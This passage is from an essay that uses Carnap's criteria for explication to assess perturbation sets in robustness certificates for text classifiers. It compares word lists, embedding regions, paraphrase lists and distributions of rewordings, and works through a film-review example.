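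| Limited changes of any kind | Very low: "dreadful" can replace "wonderful" | High: counting the changes decides membership | High: voting over hidden words works without synonym lists or access to the network's internals | High: the rule needs little more than one number |
| Cube around an embedding | Low: small cubes are nearly empty, and large ones ignore where rewordings lie | Medium: the test is sharp, but nobody can read the members off the numbers | Low to medium: the cubes that are easiest to verify contain almost no new text | High: one distance is enough once the embedding model is fixed |
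| Box around generated variants | Low to medium: it follows the variants more closely, but bad variants stretch it | Medium: the test is sharp, but the members are hard to identify | Medium: verifiers can prove most medical boxes, but only for small networks | Medium: it needs two bounds per dimension and a way to generate variants |
| Paraphrase list | Medium: whole sentences can change, but the list contains few of the possible rewordings | High for a published list, low for "whatever the model accepts" | Low for proof: each paraphrase needs its own check, and the result does not extend to the next | Low: a short list depends on complicated models to write and judge it |
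| Distribution of rewordings | Medium: it includes varied sentences, but can give harmful wordings a tiny probability | Medium: fixed settings define the probabilities, but there is no rule for membership | Medium: a sample can bound the failure rate, but only for that generator and its settings | Low: the definition includes a language model, its instructions and its settings |

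## What would an adequate explication of meaning-preserving rewording need?

No kind of perturbation set does well on all four of Carnap's criteria. Applying the criteria to the evidence on existing sets suggests that a better one would need:

- a stated purpose and a stated sense of "same meaning"
- test cases that someone fixes before building the set
- rules that take account of the surrounding text
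- measured rates of false members and missing rewordings, with people as the judges
- a structure that permits proof

### A purpose and a sense of "same meaning"

Casadio lists several ways to ask a chatbot whether it is human, including "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" A filter that only has to recognise such questions should treat these two alike, but a program that must answer yes or no should not, because a truthful chatbot would answer yes to the first and no to the second. Whether one question belongs in the other's perturbation set therefore depends on what the certificate is for.

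The statement of purpose should also specify whether ordinary customers or attackers will do the rewording, since an attacker's odd wordings matter as much as common ones.

For the film review with the slow start and the wonderful acting, the purpose could be to show that a reviewer's ordinary choice of words does not affect the label. "Same meaning" could still mean, as suggested earlier, the same report and the same strength of recommendation.

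### Test cases fixed in advance

The logician Alfred Tarski began his work on defining truth for formal languages by requiring that any such definition imply every sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." He called this a condition of material adequacy, and he also set conditions of formal correctness, which concern the exactness of the theory itself. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, compare material adequacy to Carnap's similarity criterion. They credit Tarski with stating precise conditions while the concept was still informal.

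Conditions for the film review might be:

- The original review is in the set.
- No version with "the ending relocated me" is in the set, because it uses the wrong sense of "moved".
- No version with "the acting is not wonderful" or "the acting is dreadful" is in the set.
- "It starts slowly, but the cast is superb and the finale got to me; I'd gladly see it again" is in the set.

These conditions can rule out a set in minutes, without running a classifier. A set that allows any one word to change fails because it allows the substitution involving "dreadful". Every set limited to word-for-word substitutions fails the last condition.

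The list needs both exclusions and inclusions, because the set of all possible texts would pass without the exclusions, and a set containing only the original would pass without the everyday rewording. A set containing only the original would be useless, since everyday rewordings do cause errors. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the answers of 13 language models often changed when a question was paraphrased, even if the model had answered the original correctly. Ladha and colleagues set a similar pair of minimum conditions for feasible computation, requiring that every feasible problem be computable and that some computable problems not be feasible.

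In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) builds the certificate on two finite lists that the designer declares for each text, one of rewordings that preserve its meaning and one of edits that change it. Koomullil includes both because an embedding model that placed every text at the same point would be perfectly stable under rewording but useless, since it could not distinguish a text from its negation.

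Lists like these are weaker than Tarski's condition, which covers every sentence of a language. A designer who knows the list could pass by adding the one everyday rewording to the perturbation set by hand. Somebody else should therefore withhold further test cases until the set is finished.

### Rules that take account of the surrounding text

Whether "relocated" can replace "moved" depends on the sentence, and whether "picture" can replace "film" may depend on what else has changed. A filter that checks one word at a time misses combinations of substitutions that together change the meaning, but ruling them out can make robustness harder to prove.

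Designers can reduce this problem by offering alternatives for whole clauses. If "I would happily watch this film again" can become "I would happily see this movie again" only as a unit, the awkward "see this picture again" never arises. Clauses can still clash, as when "I'd gladly see it again" follows "the ending moved me" and could mean that the reviewer wants to see only the ending again. But the twenty-word review has only three boundaries between its four clauses or clause-like parts, compared with 19 between its words.

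### Error rates that people have measured

If readers checked 300 texts drawn at random from the film review's 3.7 × 10¹⁵ variants and found no false members, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the variants are false members. The same calculation applies when 300 sampled rewordings all keep their label.

That would be much better than we would expect from the existing evidence on word lists. But 1% of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ is 37 trillion, so the set could still contain that many texts with a different meaning, and a certificate would require the classifier to give all of them the original text's label.

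A larger sample would not solve this. If the set had exactly one false member, readers would have to check 95% of the texts to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling can measure how well a set matches readers' judgements overall. To rule out false members by reading, though, readers would have to check every text, which is feasible only for a small set.

Many checks use much smaller samples. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests how language models make choices such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain. The researchers inspected 50 paraphrases and found no change of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, the rate of bad paraphrases could still be almost 6%. The paper limits its conclusion to the rewrites it tested and adds that arbitrary rewording might still have an effect.

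Checking S(x) for missing rewordings requires a sample of texts from outside it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study filters that select documents for people to review, as in the search for evidence in a lawsuit. They prove that labels for the selected documents, however many, cannot put any useful limit on how many relevant documents the filter missed, so an auditor has to examine some of the rejected ones. Similarly, readers could approve every text in S(x) without learning anything about the rewordings it leaves out.

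Drawing texts at random from outside S(x) would not work, because almost none of them would be about this film. The rarity of relevant texts also makes results easy to misread. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of all items are relevant, and an audit shows that the relevant items missed by the filter make up at most 0.5% of the total. The filter may therefore have missed half of the relevant items, even though 0.5% sounds low.

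Starting from known rewordings is easier. A researcher could ask people who have not seen S(x) to put the review in their own words, have other readers confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and count how many of the confirmed versions are in S(x). If none of 60 were, we could say with 95% confidence that S(x) contains less than about 5% of the rewordings such people write.

The results should include how far readers disagreed, because the share of readers who accept each text is more informative than the majority verdict. Suppose 40% of all readers would reject a text. A panel of five would reject it by majority vote about 32% of the time, so whether it counts as a false member depends on who is on the panel.

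Replacing readers with language models can hide this disagreement. Koomullil used three models as judges, and their agreement was at least 0.887 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This shows that the models share a standard, but people may not share it.

### A structure that permits proof

Researchers could still be unable to prove anything about a set that meets all these requirements. Current proofs rely on independent choices at each position, a limit on the number of changes, or a set small enough to check text by text.

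Clause-level alternatives keep some of this independence. For a classifier that only adds up scores, a program could take the lowest score for each clause, as it does for words. In most networks, however, clauses affect one another, and alternatives of different lengths shift all the words that follow. Programs that track a range of values at each word position cannot handle such shifts without modification. For now, clause-level sets are easiest to certify when they are small enough to check every rewording.

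### Does membership have to be yes or no?

Carnap distinguished three kinds of concept. A classificatory concept, such as "warm", sorts things into groups. A comparative concept, such as "warmer than", ranks them, and a quantitative concept, such as temperature, assigns them numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap thought that many scientific concepts had developed in this order.

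Membership in a perturbation set is classificatory. A comparative version would be a series of nested sets, and a researcher would report the largest set for which the certificate holds. Wang and colleagues' proof in *CluCERT* already has this form, with one set for each limit on the number of changed words. But this series ranks texts by how many words change, not by how well they preserve meaning. The version with "dreadful" is in the set for one change, while a careful rewording with ten new words appears only in the set for ten.

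Readers' judgements would give a better ranking. The smallest set could contain the texts that every reader accepts as meaning-preserving, the next those that at least 80% accept, and so on. Nobody would then have to decide how much disagreement makes a text a false member.

Distance between embeddings is the obvious quantitative candidate, and Koomullil tested it on 209 short questions. GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits for each question. The meaning-changing edits should lie farther from the original than the rewordings, but with the better of two embedding models, they did for only 29.7% of the questions. Embeddings of short texts mainly reflect the wording, so a negation that changes one word may lie closer to the original than a good rewording that changes most of them.

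The same test on 64 paragraphs succeeded for all of them with one model and for 63 with the other. Their median length was about 110 tokens, so this is strong evidence that distance is more reliable for longer texts, although all the paragraphs came from one dataset. The film review has twenty words, which makes it much closer in length to the short questions.

On the short questions, the better model's success also varied with the kinds of change it had to tell apart. It distinguished swaps of a named person or thing from changes in spacing, capitals or punctuation 96.7% of the time, but it distinguished changes to a single attribute, such as a date, from full paraphrases 45% of the time. Koomullil made this breakdown after seeing the overall result and treats it as exploratory.

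Koomullil's main theorem, which does not depend on this separation, shows that rewording a query changes its similarity to a stored document by at most the distance its embedding moves. The theorem also holds for short questions, but for them a small distance is poor evidence that the meaning is unchanged.

### Certificates over a distribution of rewordings

A guarantee over a distribution of rewordings limits how often the classifier fails but does not cover every text. *Lumos* dismisses word-list perturbations as "toy specifications" and argues that certificates should be statistical because some failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs.

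Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, give a simple bound of this kind. If t independently drawn paraphrases have all passed a test, then with confidence 1 − η the probability that a new one passes is at least

η^(1/t).

With η = 0.05 and t = 300, the bound is about 0.99. The tester needs 299 draws without a failure to reach 0.99, and 2,995 to reach 0.999. The bound remains valid if the tester looks at the results after every draw and decides when to stop.

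A single failure reduces the bound to zero, which is very strict. A tester who fixes the sample size at 300 in advance can instead use a standard binomial calculation. If one paraphrase in the sample fails, the tester can still conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.6% of paraphrases fail.

The same work extends its bounds to paraphrases from other sources. If a tester samples from several generators, the lowest of their bounds holds for each generator and for any mixture of them. For other distributions, the bound falls by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same group of texts. At a distance of 0.05, a bound of 0.99 becomes 0.94.

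The audit does not measure this distance, so someone has to justify it separately. That may be impossible for the film review, because a twenty-word opinion can be phrased in so many ways that people and language models rarely produce the same text. The distance could then be close to 1, which would leave no guarantee. Sampling rewordings from real users avoids the need to justify a distance.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) has a similar problem. Its method produces a set of answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The proof assumes that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of texts as paraphrasing the original. This assumption needs checking, because small changes in meaning can accumulate over repeated rewordings. If the two distributions differ by up to ε and the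 method uses m paraphrases, the guarantee can weaken by mε. With five paraphrases and ε = 0.01, it would drop from 90% to 85%.

Some distributions of prompt changes reliably preserve meaning because they are narrow. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) derives certificates against random changes to a prompt, both for single examples and for whole groups. Its experiments alter the prompt's layout or add typing errors, markup and invisible characters. Nearly every reader would accept the results as the same prompt, but none of the changes rephrases it.

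Strict and statistical guarantees can also be combined. *BEAVER* calculates firm bounds for each prompt it samples and uses statistics only to generalise across prompts. Similarly, a tester could take 300 rewordings of the film review by different people and certify a small set of word swaps around each. If all 300 certificates succeeded, the tester could say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of rewordings by such people can be certified the same way.

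Attackers would remain a problem because, as the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes, probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events.

### Improving a set by experiment and revision

Few designers will get a perturbation set right on the first attempt. In *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, Shepherd and Justus (2015) propose combining Carnap's method with experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and other experiments to study concepts. *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts* explains that they see experimental philosophy as mainly useful for "explication preparation", the stage at which someone clarifies the old concept.

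Researchers could show people pairs of film reviews that differ in one respect and ask whether both report the same things and recommend the film equally strongly. Perhaps almost everyone would accept replacing "I would" with "I'd", but people would disagree about replacing "moved me" with "made me cry". The designer of the perturbation set would then know which cases are clear before writing a rule.

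Pinder (2017), in *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?*, suggests that experiments can also directly help build fruitful concepts. For instance, if readers accepted one kind of change in hundreds of different reviews, a designer could reasonably apply it to reviews that nobody had rated. The perturbation set would then rest on a generalisation about language, which current proofs about word lists do not provide.

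Philosophers also use the name "experimental explication" for a version of Carnap's method that uses surveys throughout. Its supporters offer it as an answer to Strawson's objection. A survey can show how far a perturbation set departs from what people count as rewording, but not whether that departure is acceptable.

In *Conceptual re-engineering*, Brun (2017) argues that Carnap's two-step sequence is too rigid, and draws instead on Nelson Goodman's "dual adjustment between definition and usage". People revise a rule in light of their judgements about particular cases, and reconsider some of those judgements in light of the rule. Philosophers call the state in which the two fit together reflective equilibrium. Brun adds that people have to revise whole systems of concepts along with the theory that uses them, and that the new concepts must remain similar enough to the old ones.

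For a certificate, this means revising the perturbation set together with the proof method and the classifier. If readers reject "see this picture again", the designer could switch from words to clauses or find a proof method that can handle forbidden pairs, instead of deleting "picture".

Designers can also abuse mutual adjustment. If a classifier mislabels a version with "the finale got to me", its designer may be tempted to decide that this was never a good rewording. That would raise certified accuracy but make the certificate worth less. Changes to the set should therefore rest on the purpose or on readers' judgements, and never on the classifier's mistakes.

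Working in rounds allows revision while still fixing test cases in advance. The test cases stay fixed within a round and can change openly before the next one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require everyone to settle the filter and the audit rules before looking at the labels used for certification, so each new version of a perturbation set would need fresh texts and judgements.

### Several explicata, or none?

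Ladha and colleagues lean towards pluralism about feasible computation, the view that different purposes may call for different explicata. For example, most computer scientists take reading the whole input for granted, but specialists in property testing, who study algorithms that inspect only part of the input, treat even that as infeasible. Ladha and colleagues contrast feasibility with computability, a rare case in which one exact concept has won general acceptance.

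That success is partly due to several independent definitions of computability turning out to be equivalent. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, call this a convergence argument. Their example of divergence is methods meant to show which inputs matter most to a model's prediction. These methods often give very different results, so they cannot all be formalising the same concept. Perturbation sets diverge too, since some include "the acting is dreadful" and others exclude it.

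Bordt and colleagues also describe argument by derivation, in which one lists the properties that any good formalisation must have and proves that only one candidate has them all. This method doesn't single out one perturbation set either. Suppose we require that every harmless one-word swap count as a rewording, and that a rewording of a rewording also count as one. A chain of such swaps can turn praise into criticism, in which case no acceptable set meets both requirements. If we drop the second requirement, many sets qualify.

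The best objection to pluralism is that it makes success too easy. A team could choose whichever set its classifier handles well and claim that the set serves its own separate purpose. Pluralists can answer that a stated purpose implies test cases, which the set may fail. If two teams claim the same purpose, others can compare their sets on the same test cases and human rewordings. Pluralism therefore allows one set for comparing training methods and another for reassuring customers, but it does not make all sets for reassuring customers equally good.

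A sceptic would say that no perturbation set can be adequate for open-ended text, because people can always find another way to say something. A set broad enough to include most rewordings will also contain texts nobody has checked. Someone who shares Quine's doubts about synonymy would add that there may be no fact about which texts belong in the set.

The best reply to the sceptic is that adequacy comes in degrees and depends on the purpose. A filter for one question, or a device that takes a few spoken commands, receives far less varied input than a program that reads essays. Even a partial certificate rules out some of the mistakes that models make on everyday rewordings. This reply is convincing for narrow tasks and for users who can accept a small failure rate. The sceptic currently has the better case when a proof must cover every possible rewording of a free text, because no perturbation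 set is both that broad and structured in a way that permits proof.

### A set for the film review

The requirements can guide the design of a perturbation set for the film review. The set is meant to show that a reviewer's ordinary choice of words does not affect a positive label. For each part of the review, a designer writes three alternatives to the original, which is in the top row.

| Opening | Acting | Ending | Recommendation |
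|---|---|---|---|
| A slow start | the acting is wonderful | the ending moved me | I would happily watch this film again |
| It starts slowly | the cast is superb | the finale got to me | I'd gladly see it again |
| The opening is slow | the acting is superb | I found the ending moving | I'd be happy to watch it again |
| It takes a while to get going | the performances are wonderful | I was moved by the ending | I would happily see this movie again |

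Each text takes one entry from every column. It starts with the opening and "but", then has the acting and the ending in either order, joined by "and", and finishes with the recommendation. This gives 4⁴ × 2 = 512 texts.

Five people then read every text and judge whether it keeps the content and strength of the original, making 2,560 judgements in total. Because they read complete texts, they can catch clashes such as the unclear "it" in "I'd gladly see it again". Their answers produce nested sets, from the texts all five accept to the texts at least one accepts.

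Finally, a program runs the classifier on all 512 texts. If the classifier mislabels only texts that at most two readers accept, the certificate holds for every text that three or more accept. Removing texts from the set cannot make this proof harder, because the program checks each text separately and doesn't need access to the network's internals.

The set passes the listed test cases. It contains the original and the rewording that begins "It starts slowly", and it leaves out "relocated", "dreadful" and the negation. It accounts for context, and the panel has checked every member for a change of meaning, so nobody has to estimate the rate of false members from a sample. However, the panel has only five readers, and another five might accept different rewordings.

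The perturbation set covers possible rewordings very poorly. A real reviewer might write "Bit slow at first, but great acting and a moving end. Would watch again", which is not among the 512 texts. If a researcher asked 60 people to reword the review, perhaps none of their versions would be in the set. Testing the classifier on 300 such versions would add a statistical guarantee for ordinary reviewers, but an attacker could still use any wording outside the set.

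The set is also hard to extend to other reviews. Its definition is short, but someone had to write twelve alternatives for one twenty-word text, and a collection of 1,000 equally short reviews would need more than 2.5 million judgements. A language model could write the alternatives, but people would still have to read the combinations. Even with the order fixed, a review with twelve clauses and four versions of each would have 4¹², or nearly 17 million, texts, which is too many for a panel to read, although a computer could run a small classifier on all of them.
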